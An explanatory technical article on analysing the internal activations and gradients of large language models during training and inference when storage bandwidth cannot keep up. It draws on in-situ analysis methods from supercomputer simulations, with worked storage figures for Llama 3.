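# Analyzing the internal states of large AI models during training and inference when storage cannot keep up

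## Why internal states outgrow storage

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its internal states are the intermediate numbers it computes to make each prediction, often millions for each word. Researchers study them to learn how a model arrives at its answers. Engineers watch them for early signs of a failing training run, and some operators of deployed models run small classifiers on them to catch harmful requests. Nearly all of these numbers last for a fraction of a second before the next computation overwrites them.

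A large model produces so much internal data that saving it all to disk for later study is impossible, or too expensive to do for a whole run. Scientists who simulate flames or climates on supercomputers faced the same problem earlier. According to the report of a 2019 workshop held by ASCR, the computing research programme of the US Department of Energy, a simulation can generate up to 100,000 times as much data as the machine can export to storage. These scientists usually analyse the data inside the running job and keep only a small result, which is called in-situ analysis.

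### What a model computes, and how long it lasts

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so each token number fits in 4 bytes. A vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens would need only 2 bytes per token. The network turns each token number into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token by itself. Both parts read from the token's vector and add their output to it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

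An activation is a vector that the network computes at one layer for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 10 or the output of layer 10's attention part. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used activations to train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The activations came from four sites in every layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model: the residual stream, the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the feed-forward part's input paired with its output.

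A forward pass is one trip through all the layers. Inference, when a trained model answers a user, consists only of forward passes, and the memory holding most activations can be reused as soon as the next part of the network has read them. Keys and values, the vectors that the attention part computes for each token, are needed longer. Attention uses them again when processing later tokens, so a server usually holds them until the answer is complete. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, they take up about 131 KB per token.

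Training adds a backward pass. The network predicts each next token, and a formula combines its errors into a single number, the loss. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which has one number for every weight in the model. Each number is how much, and in which direction, the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. An update rule, the optimizer, uses the gradient once to adjust the weights, and the next batch of text produces a new gradient.

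A training job has to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. *TokenSeek* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a short derivation. Suppose a layer takes an input z, computes a = zW + b with weights W and offset b, and outputs σ(a), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Carrying the gradient back through the layer requires σ′(a)W, and computing σ′(a) requires a, so the job keeps a for every layer and every token in the batch. *TokenSeek* puts activations at 87% of the memory used in fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, with the weights, gradients and optimizer state sharing the rest.

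The job also periodically writes a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's records from which it can resume after a failure. Failures are routine at this scale. The Llama Team counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone (a GPU is the processor that does the model's arithmetic). Of the data described so far, usually only the tokens and checkpoints are stored on disk.

### One model worked in full

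The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, meaning that its residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers. At the common precision of 2 bytes a number, saving the residual stream once per layer takes

32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes per token,

or about 262 KB. The token itself takes 4 bytes, so the internal record is some 65,000 times larger than the text that gave rise to it. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. As token numbers, that text occupies 60 terabytes. The residual vectors would occupy about 3.9 exabytes, and an exabyte is a million terabytes.

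The storage system behind the Llama 3 runs offered 240 petabytes (0.24 exabytes) on 7,500 servers with solid-state drives. It could write 2 terabytes a second steadily and 7 at its peak. The residual vectors of the small model would fill it sixteen times over. Writing them at the steady rate would take 23 days and leave no bandwidth for anything else.

Speed becomes the harder limit with the largest model in the family, which has 405 billion weights, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Saving one residual vector per layer takes 4.1 MB per token, or 64 exabytes over the model's 15.6 trillion training tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 GPUs, each doing about 400 trillion operations a second, which works out to 67 days of computing and 2.7 million tokens a second. At that rate, the residual vectors would take up 11 terabytes a second, which is well above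 the storage system's peak speed and would fill all 240 petabytes in six hours.

These figures are from 2024, and storage has grown since. In an engineering post on its storage, Meta (2026) mentions hundreds of exabyte-scale clusters serving all of its products. The company could therefore physically store a few exabytes, but holding one vector per layer from a small model would take several whole clusters. Demand has also grown. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists reported training sets of about 22 trillion and 40 trillion tokens for two later models, and at 40 trillion tokens the 32-layer example comes to 10.5 exabytes. Meta says that over the longer run computing performance has roughly tripled every two years while storage and network performance have grown more slowly, so the gap in the example is more likely to widen than to close.

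The residual stream is also small compared with other internal states. The feed-forward part of the 8-billion-weight Llama model produces a wider vector of 14,336 numbers, which adds 0.9 MB per token across the layers. Attention weights take even more space, because the network computes one for every pair of tokens. Zeng and colleagues find that the number of activations in a layer grows with B·n·s² + B·s·H, where B is the number of texts in the batch, n the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention computation), s the length of the text in tokens and H the width. The s² term soon dominates as texts get longer. For this model on texts of 8,192 tokens, the attention weights average about 8 MB per token, thirty times the residual stream. Most current software computes them in blocks and never holds them all at once, so saving them requires extra work.

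The storage needed for gradients grows with the number of weights and steps, not the number of tokens. Meta accumulated gradients at 4 bytes per number, or 1.6 terabytes per step for the 405-billion-weight model. At 16 million tokens per batch, the run had close to a million steps, so storing all its gradients would take another 1.6 exabytes.

### The path from processor to disk

Activations start in the GPU's own memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists 288 GB of this memory for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, readable at 22 terabytes a second. To leave the GPU, data must cross a link to the server's main memory, called host memory. In most servers this link is PCIe, the standard connector for expansion cards. ServeTheHome's report from the 2026 Hot Chips conference describes a fifth-generation PCIe interface with 16 lanes on the Rubin GPU. Such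 a link carries about 64 GB a second in one direction, and copying activations out of a live inference server can fill it.

Rubin GPUs paired with NVIDIA's Vera processor have a faster route. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the link between them as 1.8 terabytes a second, seven times PCIe's sixth generation. That ratio is right only if the figure counts both directions, which means 900 GB a second each way. Two GPUs share the link, so one GPU can send roughly 450 GB a second. The link connects them to up to 1.5 terabytes of host memory, which has a bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes a second. A local flash drive usually connects through four PCIe lanes, which limits it to about 16 GB a second on the fifth generation. The shared file system is outside the server, and if the 16,384 GPUs in the largest Llama 3 run had divided the file system's 2 terabytes a second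 equally, each would have had 122 MB a second.

The table applies these rates to the residual vectors of one million tokens from the small Llama model, 262 GB in all.

| Step | Rate | Time for 262 GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 22 TB/s | 0.01 seconds |
| Vera–Rubin link, one GPU's share | about 450 GB/s | 0.6 seconds |
| PCIe, fifth generation, 16 lanes | about 64 GB/s | 4 seconds |
| Host memory | 1.2 TB/s | 0.2 seconds |
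| One local flash drive | at most 16 GB/s | 16 seconds or more |
| Shared file system, one GPU's share | 122 MB/s | 36 minutes |

The last row mixes a 2024 storage system with 2026 processors, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the first and last rows differ by a factor of 180,000.

The first bottleneck depends on what the analyst wants to save. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second on the small model processes about 8,300 tokens a second and produces 2.2 GB of residual vectors in that time. PCIe can carry that. Eight such GPUs in one server produce 17 GB a second, slightly more than a single drive can accept, and around 900 of them saturate a shared system that takes 2 terabytes a second. Attention weights would come to about 70 GB a second per GPU, so the PCIe link would be the first bottleneck. Host memory can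 serve as a buffer, but two GPUs sending only residual vectors fill 1.5 terabytes in under six minutes. GPU memory is also too small. NVIDIA specifies 12 petabytes for a site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, about a three-hundredth of the 3.9 exabytes, and training already uses that memory for other purposes.

When a step cannot pass data on as fast as it arrives, the steps before it stall in turn until the GPU has to wait. This is called backpressure. During training, GPUs synchronise at regular intervals, so one slow GPU holds up all the others. Checkpoints alone can cause backpressure. The Llama Team reported that checkpoint writes saturated their storage for short periods, and Meta's later post describes bursts of checkpoint traffic that led to congestion, repeated transfers and stalled GPUs.

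Operators also have little reason to buy storage bandwidth far beyond what checkpoints need. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, a study of 40 production runs by the storage vendor VAST Data, reports that checkpoints drained to shared storage at 50 to 200 GB a second. In most runs, the median overlap between checkpointing and training was under 10% of training time. Writing the 3.9 exabytes at 200 GB a second would take seven and a half months.

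### Analysing data before it reaches storage

The traditional way to work with simulation output is post hoc analysis: the job writes its data to storage, and a separate program reads them back later. The alternative acquired so many names that more than fifty specialists spent a year sorting them out. The resulting paper by Childs, Ahern and colleagues, in *A Terminology for In Situ Visualization and Analysis Systems*, defines in-situ processing broadly, as processing data while a job generates them, wherever that happens. Thirty per cent of the group would have preferred another term. (Hardware makers also use "in-situ processing" for computation inside a storage device, which is a different idea.)

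A narrower usage is more useful for AI models. In-situ analysis then means analysis inside the job, on the machines that generate the data, while in-transit analysis means analysis on separate machines that receive the data over the network as the job runs. *Towards In-transit Analysis on Supercomputing Environments* (2018) makes the same distinction and describes the tradeoffs. In-situ analysis avoids moving the data, and sometimes copying them, but it competes with the simulation for processors and memory. In-transit analysis doesn't use the simulation's processors, but it needs a way to send the data out as they are produced.

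Sending data elsewhere for analysis can take more time than it saves. *In Situ In Transit Hybrid Analysis with Catalyst-ADIOS2* (2024) identifies transfer time as the main drawback of in-transit analysis at scale, and tests shrinking the data in place and sending only what remains. Simple measures, such as resampling to a coarser grid or dropping unused fields, brought large gains. The problem is worse in a training cluster, where the network is already busy carrying gradients and weights between GPUs.

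Childs and colleagues list three options for when the analysis falls behind. The job can stall until the analysis catches up, a buffer can hold the raw data using extra memory, or the analysis can abandon its current work and restart on newer data. The third option keeps the job running at full speed but leaves gaps in the record.

Any step that shrinks data before someone keeps them is a reduction, and its size depends heavily on its type. For the small Llama model:

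- Saving the residual stream at one layer out of 32 leaves 8 KB per token, or 123 petabytes over the whole run, about half of the 240-petabyte system.
- Saving all layers for one token in a thousand leaves 3.9 petabytes.
- A probe, a small classifier that reads an activation and outputs a score for one property, leaves 30 terabytes at 2 bytes per token.
- The mean and variance of every coordinate at every layer take about 1 MB, however many tokens go into them.

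Childs and colleagues call the last of these a fixed output because its size does not depend on the input. It is also easy to compute across machines, since each GPU can keep a count, a sum and a sum of squares for its own tokens, and adding these up gives the totals for the whole batch. A record that can be combined this way is called a mergeable summary.

Each reduction makes some questions impossible to answer later. The mean and variance don't show which token had an unusual activation, a probe score can't be used to study some other property, and a one-in-a-thousand sample will probably miss an event that happens once. A trigger partly solves this problem. It is a test that takes little compute, runs all the time, and determines when to save more data or start a more compute-intensive analysis. A training job might track one statistic per layer and save full activations only when that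 statistic jumps. The designer still has to guess in advance which kinds of jumps will be worth saving.

### Regeneration

Some internal states don't need to be stored because an analyst can recompute them. Training software already does this within a single step. Zeng and colleagues explain that the software can store some activations during the forward pass and recompute the others as needed during the backward pass, which saves memory but requires more computation. This technique is called gradient checkpointing and is unrelated to checkpoints saved on disk.

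The same trade-off applies over longer periods, when analysts regenerate activations from saved weights and tokens. An ordinary forward pass on these determines every activation, up to rounding. An analyst who keeps the small Llama model's 16 GB of weights and 4 bytes per token can recover any of a token's 262 KB of activations on demand. He et al. obtained their activations by running the model on text from a public corpus. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used the same method on a much smaller scale. They wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each, differing in a detail irrelevant to the answer, and read the residual stream at the last token of each prompt to predict whether such details would disturb the model's confidence.

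Before any experiment, Mishra and colleagues also checked for each model that repeated extraction gave the same values. Values can differ between extractions because computers round after each addition, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers affects the last digits. That order can change with the type of GPU, the software version or the number of requests in a batch. The differences hardly affect an average, but they can matter for a score close to a threshold. They can matter more if the model generates its answer again, since one changed token alters everything after it. Feeding the saved tokens back in prevents the tokens from changing.

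Regenerating internal states takes a forward pass, about two operations per weight per token, or a third of the compute needed to train on the same token. This is trivial for a sample of a few million tokens, but regenerating the complete set for all 15 trillion takes a third of the training compute each time. Whether storing or regenerating costs less depends on how often the data will be used, and projects that train sparse autoencoders have done both.

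States from the training run are harder to recover. Running the finished model over its training text yields the finished model's activations, which may differ greatly from those the half-trained model had when it first processed the same text. To recover those earlier activations, or the gradient of a particular step, an analyst needs the weights from that step and the exact batch. Saving the weights of the 405-billion-weight model at every step would take about 0.8 exabytes, which is less than the activations would take but still more than three times the capacity of the Llama 3 storage system. With only occasional checkpoints, the analyst has to restart from the nearest earlier one and replay the steps in between with the same data order, optimizer state and random settings, and rounding differences build up during the replay.

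The tokens needed to regenerate activations can be missing too. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training text, which is lost unless the training job logs it. An operator who deletes users' conversations for privacy cannot regenerate their activations later, so any analysis of those activations has to happen while the request is running.

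## Analysis during supercomputer simulations

Scientists analysed simulations inside the running job long before storage became a problem. In 1964, Zajac computed the paths of two orbiting bodies and sent the frames of a movie directly to film. *In Situ Methods, Infrastructures, and Applications on High Performance Computing Platforms* (Bauer, Abbasi and colleagues, 2016) gives this as perhaps the earliest documented example. In the 1990s the usual purpose was steering, in which a person watches the results and changes the simulation as it runs. One group connected a model of underground flow to a visualisation program so that engineers could quickly try different well positions in a reservoir.

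The main motive for analyzing data during a simulation changed as processors outpaced disks. For Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Bauer and colleagues put the combined rate of the processors at 125 petabytes a second, the memory at 4.5 petabytes a second, the network at 24 terabytes a second and the file system at 1.4 terabytes a second. The processors could process about 90,000 bytes for each byte that reached disk. Oak Ridge's next machine, Summit, was to have more than five times Titan's computing power with no improvement in storage, which would push the ratio above 400,000.

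A simulation updates every cell of a grid at each small time step. Scientists who can't save every step usually save a full copy of the grid, called a snapshot, at long intervals. Some also use a coarser grid than the machine could handle, because saving the finer one would take too long. Analysis during the run can avoid both the long gaps between snapshots and the loss of spatial detail. In 2006, Ellsworth and colleagues used shared memory to pass the output of a weather-forecasting code to visualisation software as it ran, which increased the time resolution of their animations by a factor of 864.

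Another reason to run the analysis on the main machine was to save some of the money that computing centres often spent on separate visualisation machines. These could make up a significant part of a facility and needed their own support staff.

### A combustion simulation split between two groups of machines

Flames contain many small, fast-moving, short-lived structures. According to a poster from SDAV, an institute for scientific data management and visualisation, combustion codes saved only one time step in 400 to limit the size of their output and the time spent writing it. A pocket of burning gas that lasts 40 steps would then have a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a snapshot and would never appear in two, so nobody could follow its movement, even though the simulation had computed it in full.

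*Combining In-situ and In-transit Processing to Enable Extreme-Scale Scientific Analysis* (Bennett, Abbasi and colleagues, 2012) divides the analysis between the processors running the simulation and a second group of machines. Each simulation processor holds one block of the grid and computes a partial result from it while the data are still in memory. The partial results then go over the network to the second group, which assembles them while the simulation continues.

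Statistics are mergeable summaries, so they divide easily in this way. For each variable, such as temperature, a processor needs only the number of cells n, their mean m, and the sum S of their squared distances from the mean. If one block has n₁, m₁ and S₁, another has n₂, m₂ and S₂, and d = m₂ − m₁, then the two blocks together have

n = n₁ + n₂

m = m₁ + d·n₂/n

S = S₁ + S₂ + d²·n₁n₂/n

and the variance is S/n. Adding up plain squares gives the same answer on paper, but it loses accuracy on a computer when the mean is large compared with the spread. A block of a million cells takes up 8 MB per variable at 8 bytes a number, while the three statistics take up 24 bytes. Nearly all the work is in the first pass over the block, and the final stage is so small that it could run almost anywhere.

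The topological analysis, which identifies burning regions, is harder to divide. A burning region is a connected group of grid cells where fuel burns faster than a threshold the scientist chooses. The right threshold is rarely obvious in advance, so a merge tree records the regions for every threshold. As the threshold falls from the highest value in the grid, a new region appears at each local peak, grows, and eventually joins a neighbouring one. The tree has a leaf for each peak and a branching point for each join, and it stores the values at which they occur. Cutting the tree at a given height gives the regions for that threshold without the original grid.

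Each processor can build a tree for its own block, but a flame that crosses from one block into the next appears as two regions in two trees. Joining the trees requires the values along the border. A cube with 100 cells on each side has about 59,000 cells on its surface, so even a tree that included all of them would keep only 6% of the block's cells, plus the peaks and joins inside it. As the joining proceeds, fewer and larger trees remain, so if the simulation's processors did this work, thousands of them would have to wait for a handful. Separate machines can join the trees without holding up the simulation.

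The second stage can take longer than the interval between analyses if there are enough machines. Suppose the simulation sends a set of trees every 10 seconds and joining the trees in a set takes a minute. Six groups of machines can keep up by taking the sets in turn, though each result arrives a minute late. That delay is fine for a scientific record but would be a problem for an analysis meant to control the simulation.

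The data travelled through ADIOS, a library that many simulation codes already used to write files. The code calls the same output functions, and the user edits one configuration file to send the data to another machine's memory instead of to disk. SDAV reports that this allowed combustion researchers to run their analysis up to 40 times as often without the overhead of writing files. Forty times as often as one step in 400 is every tenth step, so the pocket of gas that lasted 40 steps would appear four times.

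Bauer and colleagues point to two benefits of the topological part. Dividing the grid into regions sped up the calculation of statistics about burning areas, and the reduced record could still support analysis at several fuel-consumption thresholds. A scientist reading the record later can change the threshold, but can't switch to regions based on another variable unless someone also built a tree for that variable.

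### Shared memory, copies and pauses

The combustion study used one of several possible arrangements. An analysis program can read the simulation's memory directly, which takes no extra space for the data but requires the program to handle the simulation's data layout. Working on a copy instead takes extra memory and transfer time, but it keeps the two programs separate, which can make both simpler to write.

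The simulation can pause during the analysis or continue alongside it. Pausing guarantees that the data do not change, and the delay is easy to measure because every second of analysis adds a second to the run. If the simulation continues, it will soon overwrite the arrays, so the analysis usually needs a copy. The two programs may also compete for memory bandwidth and the network, even if they use different processors.

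The analysis can run on the simulation's own processor cores, on a few cores set aside in each server, or on separate servers. In the first case, the simulation usually pauses and shares its memory with the analysis, while in the last, it usually copies data to the other servers. Other combinations are possible. Damaris/Viz, for example, can reserve some cores in each server for the analysis while the simulation runs on the rest. The best choice can vary within a single project. For FLASH, a code that simulates exploding stars, researchers tested a calculation of swirling motion both inside the simulation and on separate machines. FLASH sometimes needs most of a server's memory for the physics, which leaves too little for a memory-intensive analysis.

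ParaView Catalyst, one of the most widely deployed libraries for this work, normally pauses the simulation and runs in the same memory. A developer adds three routines to the simulation, which start Catalyst, call it at each time step, and shut it down. Describing the simulation's data in the format that Catalyst's tools expect is the difficult part. By 2016, the largest Catalyst run had used about 256,000 processes. Researchers have since attached Catalyst to a neural network.

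A more recent library, libyt, makes it possible to measure the overhead of pausing a simulation and using shared memory. It runs yt, a Python package for analysing astrophysical data, inside the simulation (Tsai, Schive and Turk, 2025). Large simulations consist of many processes, each responsible for part of the grid, and libyt starts a Python interpreter in every one. At chosen points, the simulation pauses until all the interpreters have run the same Python function.

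The library gives Python the address, dimensions and number format of each array in the simulation's memory, so Python can use the arrays directly without copying the grid. The arrays are read-only, so a mistake in a script can't silently change the physics. Derived quantities need new memory, because a function in the simulation code computes them when the script requests them. A script written for saved files needs only two changed lines to work inside the simulation.

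One test simulated the collapse and explosion of a massive star, saving a snapshot every 2 milliseconds of simulated time. The snapshots grew from 7.5 GB to 90 GB. Some of the instabilities the researchers wanted to study develop within 0.5 to 1 millisecond, so they could grow and change between snapshots. With libyt, the researchers saved two slices through the star every 0.2 milliseconds, each in a file of 50 to 200 MB. Even at the largest size, the twenty files saved per snapshot interval total 4 GB, less than a twentieth of the largest snapshot. The analysis took 3 to 5% of the total run time.

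How much time the analysis takes depends on how often it runs and how much it does. In a dwarf-galaxy simulation, producing plots ten times as often as snapshots took about 3% of the run time. In a simulation of a hypothetical form of dark matter, producing plots about 300 times as often as snapshots took 15%.

Memory was the larger cost in both of the simulations that Tsai and colleagues profiled:

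| Memory per process | Exploding star (GAMER code) | Galaxy (Enzo code) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 3,133 MB | 551 MB |
| Added by libyt | 248 MB | 300 MB |
| Added by the Python script | 346 MB | 147 MB |
| Total increase | 19% | 81% |

Much of the increase in memory use for the galaxy simulation comes from derived quantities such as temperature, which the Enzo version computes in advance rather than on request. A badly chosen Python function can increase memory use far more. In an artificial test with two million small grids, printing a summary of the grid structure took four times as much memory as the test program. If total memory use exceeds the server's capacity, the simulation may crash along with the analysis.

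Running the analysis in the simulation's own processes creates other risks. In one of libyt's two modes, any error in the Python script ends the whole simulation. In the other, libyt records the error and the simulation continues. The processes also have to read data together, even when each already holds the data it needs. If a script has only one process save a figure, and saving it requires more data, that process waits indefinitely for the others.

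Tsai and colleagues also ran the same analysis on saved files, and libyt was 20 to 45% faster because it didn't have to load anything from disk. They left out the time needed to write the files, so the full saving is probably larger. The advantage shrank as the number of processes grew. In a separate test of exchanging data between processes, performance was close to ideal up to about 32 processes and then became much worse. The test stopped at 256 processes, a thousandth of the number in Catalyst's largest run, so it is weak evidence of how libyt would perform at that scale.

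### Choosing the question before seeing the data

An analysis inside the job computes only what someone programmed beforehand. With saved data, a scientist who notices something odd can look at a flow from another angle, move a threshold or try a different method. Bauer and colleagues describe aircraft engineers who were slow to adopt in-situ images and statistics because they feared these wouldn't be enough to answer questions that came up later. They also describe a climate-modelling project whose policy was to save full results, however much I/O that required.

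The objection is strongest for exploratory research. In *The Recycler*, Rao, Berrill and colleagues (2026) note that reducing data effectively requires knowing which parts of a simulation drive the outcome, which is often what researchers hoped to learn from the data. Tsai and colleagues recommend saving files when the scientific goals are still unclear. The objection is weaker when a project has a fixed list of measurements, or when the simulation needs little enough computing time to repeat.

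Tsai and colleagues suggest treating the simulation code, its starting parameters and the analysis script as a complete record from which others can reproduce the results. Repeating a simulation is similar to regenerating a model's activations, but it generally takes more computation because each time step depends on the one before. To study step 50,000, a scientist has to compute all the earlier steps or restart from a saved state, whereas a language model can process one stored text without processing the others.

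Triggers reduce the need to guess when something interesting will happen. In *A Flexible System For In Situ Triggers*, Larsen, Woods and colleagues (2018) divide a trigger into a condition and an action. The condition can depend on the shape of the grid, the values in it or the performance of the program. They built the system into Ascent, a library for in-situ analysis, where the condition is a true-or-false expression. Ascent's documentation page *Triggers* lists saving time and debugging among the reasons to use triggers.

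The time a trigger saves depends on how long each check takes and how often a check sets off the analysis. Suppose a simulation has 1,000 steps, an analysis takes 10 seconds and a check takes 0.1 seconds. Running the analysis at every step takes 10,000 seconds. If the trigger instead checks every step and fires 20 times, the checks take 100 seconds and the analyses take 200, for a total of 300 seconds. A trigger saves little or no time if its check takes nearly as long as the analysis or if it fires at almost every step. Savings are harder to predict in real simulations. In *Trigger Happy*, Larsen, Harrison and colleagues developed and validated a cost model to help scientists judge whether a particular trigger is worthwhile.

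Triggers can also control a running simulation by making choices that would otherwise need a person, as in *Automated In Situ Computational Steering Using Ascent's Capable Yes-No Machine* (Lawson, Harrison and colleagues, 2021). But the scientist still has to describe the event in advance. If the trigger fires when the event starts, the steps that led up to it are lost unless the job has kept them in memory.

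Another response is to save results that people can explore later. Cinema, a system that Ahrens and colleagues presented in 2014, renders images during the simulation for many viewpoints, times and types of visualisation, and stores them in a database. A viewer can then move around the data by switching between images, and can also change the colours and lighting. Bauer and colleagues describe scientists using Cinema with an ocean model to examine water masses by temperature and saltiness and to compare currents with observations. Cinema made those images from saved output, so this example is not evidence that it saves storage.

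Storing images instead of raw data saves much space only when the grid is large. The ocean model had 1.8 million cells across its surface and 40 levels, so five variables at 8 bytes each would take 2.9 GB per time step. A database with 100 viewpoints, ten contour levels and five variables needs 5,000 images, which at half a megabyte each take 2.5 GB, only slightly less than the raw data. For a grid a thousand times larger, the images would take the same space, but the raw data would grow to 2.9 TB. Images also limit what a scientist can measure afterwards, since most of them record only the visible surfaces.

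Other projects save raw data for only the most important regions or times. In a simulation of a helicopter landing on a moving ship, engineers extracted surfaces from the airflow every five steps. Each extract was about 5% of the size of the full data, and producing it could take as little as 2 to 3% of the solver's run time. Nuclear engineers studying vibration in fuel rods simulated a 9-metre rod but kept data for only a third of a metre around one of its supports, to analyse the flow there in detail later. Neither group could later investigate anything outside its selection. Compression instead keeps the whole grid, and some schemes guarantee a limit on the error at each point.

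The reduction can also allow for changes that scientists are likely to want. Bremer, Landge and colleagues, in *In-situ Analysis of Large Scale Combustion Simulations*, favour reduced records that let scientists redefine features afterwards, as the merge tree does for burning regions. Sometimes the reduced record is better than the data usually saved. To trace how particles move through a fluid, scientists traditionally save the velocity at every grid point, but only at some time steps, and estimate the motion in between. Agranovsky and colleagues instead followed a set of particles during the run, when every step was available, and later used those particles' paths to work out new ones. According to Bauer and colleagues, this was faster and more accurate, and took less storage.

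### Training a network on the stream

Rao and colleagues went further and used the passing data to train a neural network, which became the reduced record. Their simulations model a compact particle accelerator, in which a laser pulse travels through an ionised gas and electrons gain energy in the wave behind it. Each simulation runs for 110,000 steps and makes its electric, magnetic and current fields available at every tenth step. Storing all of this output would take 138 TB per simulation. The researchers saved only 11 snapshots (138 GB) from each and streamed data to the training job over the computer network.

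Training on stored data normally draws samples in random order, but a simulation produces them in sequence, and a network trained on a sequence tends to forget what it learned earlier. The Recycler therefore keeps a small reserve of old samples in memory. Each training process holds the four newest samples from its simulation and up to 24 older ones. When a new sample arrives, the one of the four that training has used most often moves to the older group, which drops a random sample once it is full. Of the 32 samples in each batch, 24 come from the stream and eight from snapshots saved on disk, mostly from earlier simulations.

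Even this short memory, which includes nine samples from disk, occupies 42 GB per training process, and eight such processes share a server. To make the samples fit, the job requests only a central window from each simulation, about 8% of the grid, and then trains on small random cubes cut from it. The network therefore learns from much less than the 138 TB available.

The network is a masked autoencoder, trained to reconstruct missing parts of its input. The software divides each cube into 512 patches and gives the network about a tenth of them. (One passage of the paper reverses the proportions, with a tenth hidden.) No one has to label the data or specify which physical features are important, but the training method still influences what the network retains.

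Rao and colleagues ran between 8 and 256 simulations at once on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Each simulation used four servers and fed one training process. The largest run used 1,056 servers, 32 of them for training. When a simulation ended, a supervisor program started another on the same servers with different laser settings.

Training scaled well at first, but efficiency fell to about 31% with 256 simulations, when the job used 32 times the resources to process only about ten times as many samples a second. The researchers attribute this mainly to the step in which all the training processes average their gradients, which takes longer as more processes take part. Stalls in data loading can also slow training. In a smaller test that read only from disk, two changes to the loading software cut the median time per training step from 1.65 seconds to 0.26. The scaling figures are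 approximate, because two runs with 128 simulations differed by 12% in speed for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

To find out whether the network had learned useful physics, the researchers froze it and trained a linear probe to predict the average energy of the accelerated electrons. The probe used data from only the first half of each simulation. On unseen simulations, it accounted for about 59% of the variation in energy, and up to 76% when the researchers left out data from near one edge. The time step alone accounted for none of the variation. A physicist's estimate from the saved snapshots had similar accuracy but used those from the whole run.

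The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The simulations were new to the probe, but they came from the data used to train the network. The probe also learned from only 77 simulations, which covered a narrow range of laser settings. More importantly, Rao and colleagues don't report how well a network trained only on the saved snapshots would have done. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the streamed data improved the network, or whether 11 snapshots per simulation would have been enough.

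## Statistics and alarms during model training

*In situ TensorView* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2018) attached Catalyst, the simulation library that produces images while a job runs, to convolutional networks, a design for recognising images. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. Each filter produces a new picture, called a feature map, that is bright where the filter's pattern occurs.

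TensorView read the weights and feature maps of the first convolutional layer as the network ran. It could have read every layer, but the first produces the largest feature maps. The first layer is also the last that the backward pass reaches, so vanishing or exploding gradients are most likely to be visible there. TensorView summed the feature maps of all the images in a batch, pixel by pixel, so the size of its output did not depend on the batch size. Connecting one type of data took fewer than 20 lines of code. TensorView sent the data over a network connection to ParaView, a visualisation program, which drew the weights as a grid of coloured blocks and the path of any three weights as a line through space. ParaView also showed the feature maps as pictures and as curves, and gave filters with strongly correlated maps the same colour.

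The researchers tested TensorView on a small network for reading handwritten digits, a simplified LeNet-5 with 16 filters in its first layer. When they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, to 0.05, the weights moved in a straight line and then stopped changing. At 0.001, the weights kept moving throughout the 44,000 steps. The coloured curves also showed which filters did nearly the same job. The researchers could delete one such filter and add its weights in the next layer to those of the filter it resembled, with little effect on the output. They removed four of the 16 filters this way, and the smaller network reached 99.17% accuracy. A weakness of the method is that two filters can have similar totals for a batch and still respond differently to individual images.

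The second test used VGG16, a larger network that was already trained. Its first layer produces 3.2 million numbers per image. Saved as text, these numbers took up 85 MB and loaded into ParaView in about a minute, while a binary file took up 35 MB and loaded in two to three seconds. The direct connection used no files. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much any of this slowed the network down.

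*Loss-contribution-based in situ visualization for neural network training* (Lee, 2021) uses two numbers that the training job has already computed for each activation, its value f and the slope b of the loss with respect to that value. If the loss changed linearly as the activation went from zero to f, the activation would have added f × b to the loss. Summing these products over a layer gives a score for each input. According to Lee, other visualisation methods of the time would slow training because they had to extract and combine all of a network's intermediate results, which can be millions of values for one input.

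The extra work raised the operation count for the 50 convolutional layers of ResNet50, another image network, from 337 million to 339 million, an increase of less than 1%. This count covers only arithmetic, not the time for reading memory and drawing pictures. In a test on a standard set of 60,000 small images, Lee displayed the 64 images with the highest scores and found one labelled as a truck that showed two people.

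Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. VGG16's weights take up about 580 MB, compared with 16 GB for the small Llama model, and neither paper tested a network split across many machines. Lee's idea of reusing values from the two passes remains more useful, because methods that compare the gradients of individual training examples can start from the same values.

### Combining statistics across machines

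A large training run spreads each batch over thousands of GPUs, so any statistic for the whole batch has to combine results from all of them. Mergeable summaries can be combined in this way. *Mergeable Summaries*, by Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, also requires the combined summary to stay within the same size and error limits as the originals.

The count, mean and sum of squared distances from the combustion example merge with no error except rounding. Suppose one GPU has the values 1, 2 and 3 for some activation, and another has 7 and 9. The first group has a mean of 2 and the second a mean of 8, so the means differ by 6. In both groups, the squared distances from the mean add up to 2. Together they give

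n = 3 + 2 = 5

m = 2 + 6 × 2/5 = 4.4

S = 2 + 2 + 6² × (3 × 2)/5 = 47.2

and the variance is 47.2/5 = 9.44, exactly what the five values give when taken together. Most of it comes from the last term, which accounts for the distance between the two groups. The GPUs can merge their results in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. With 16,384 GPUs, this takes 14 rounds.

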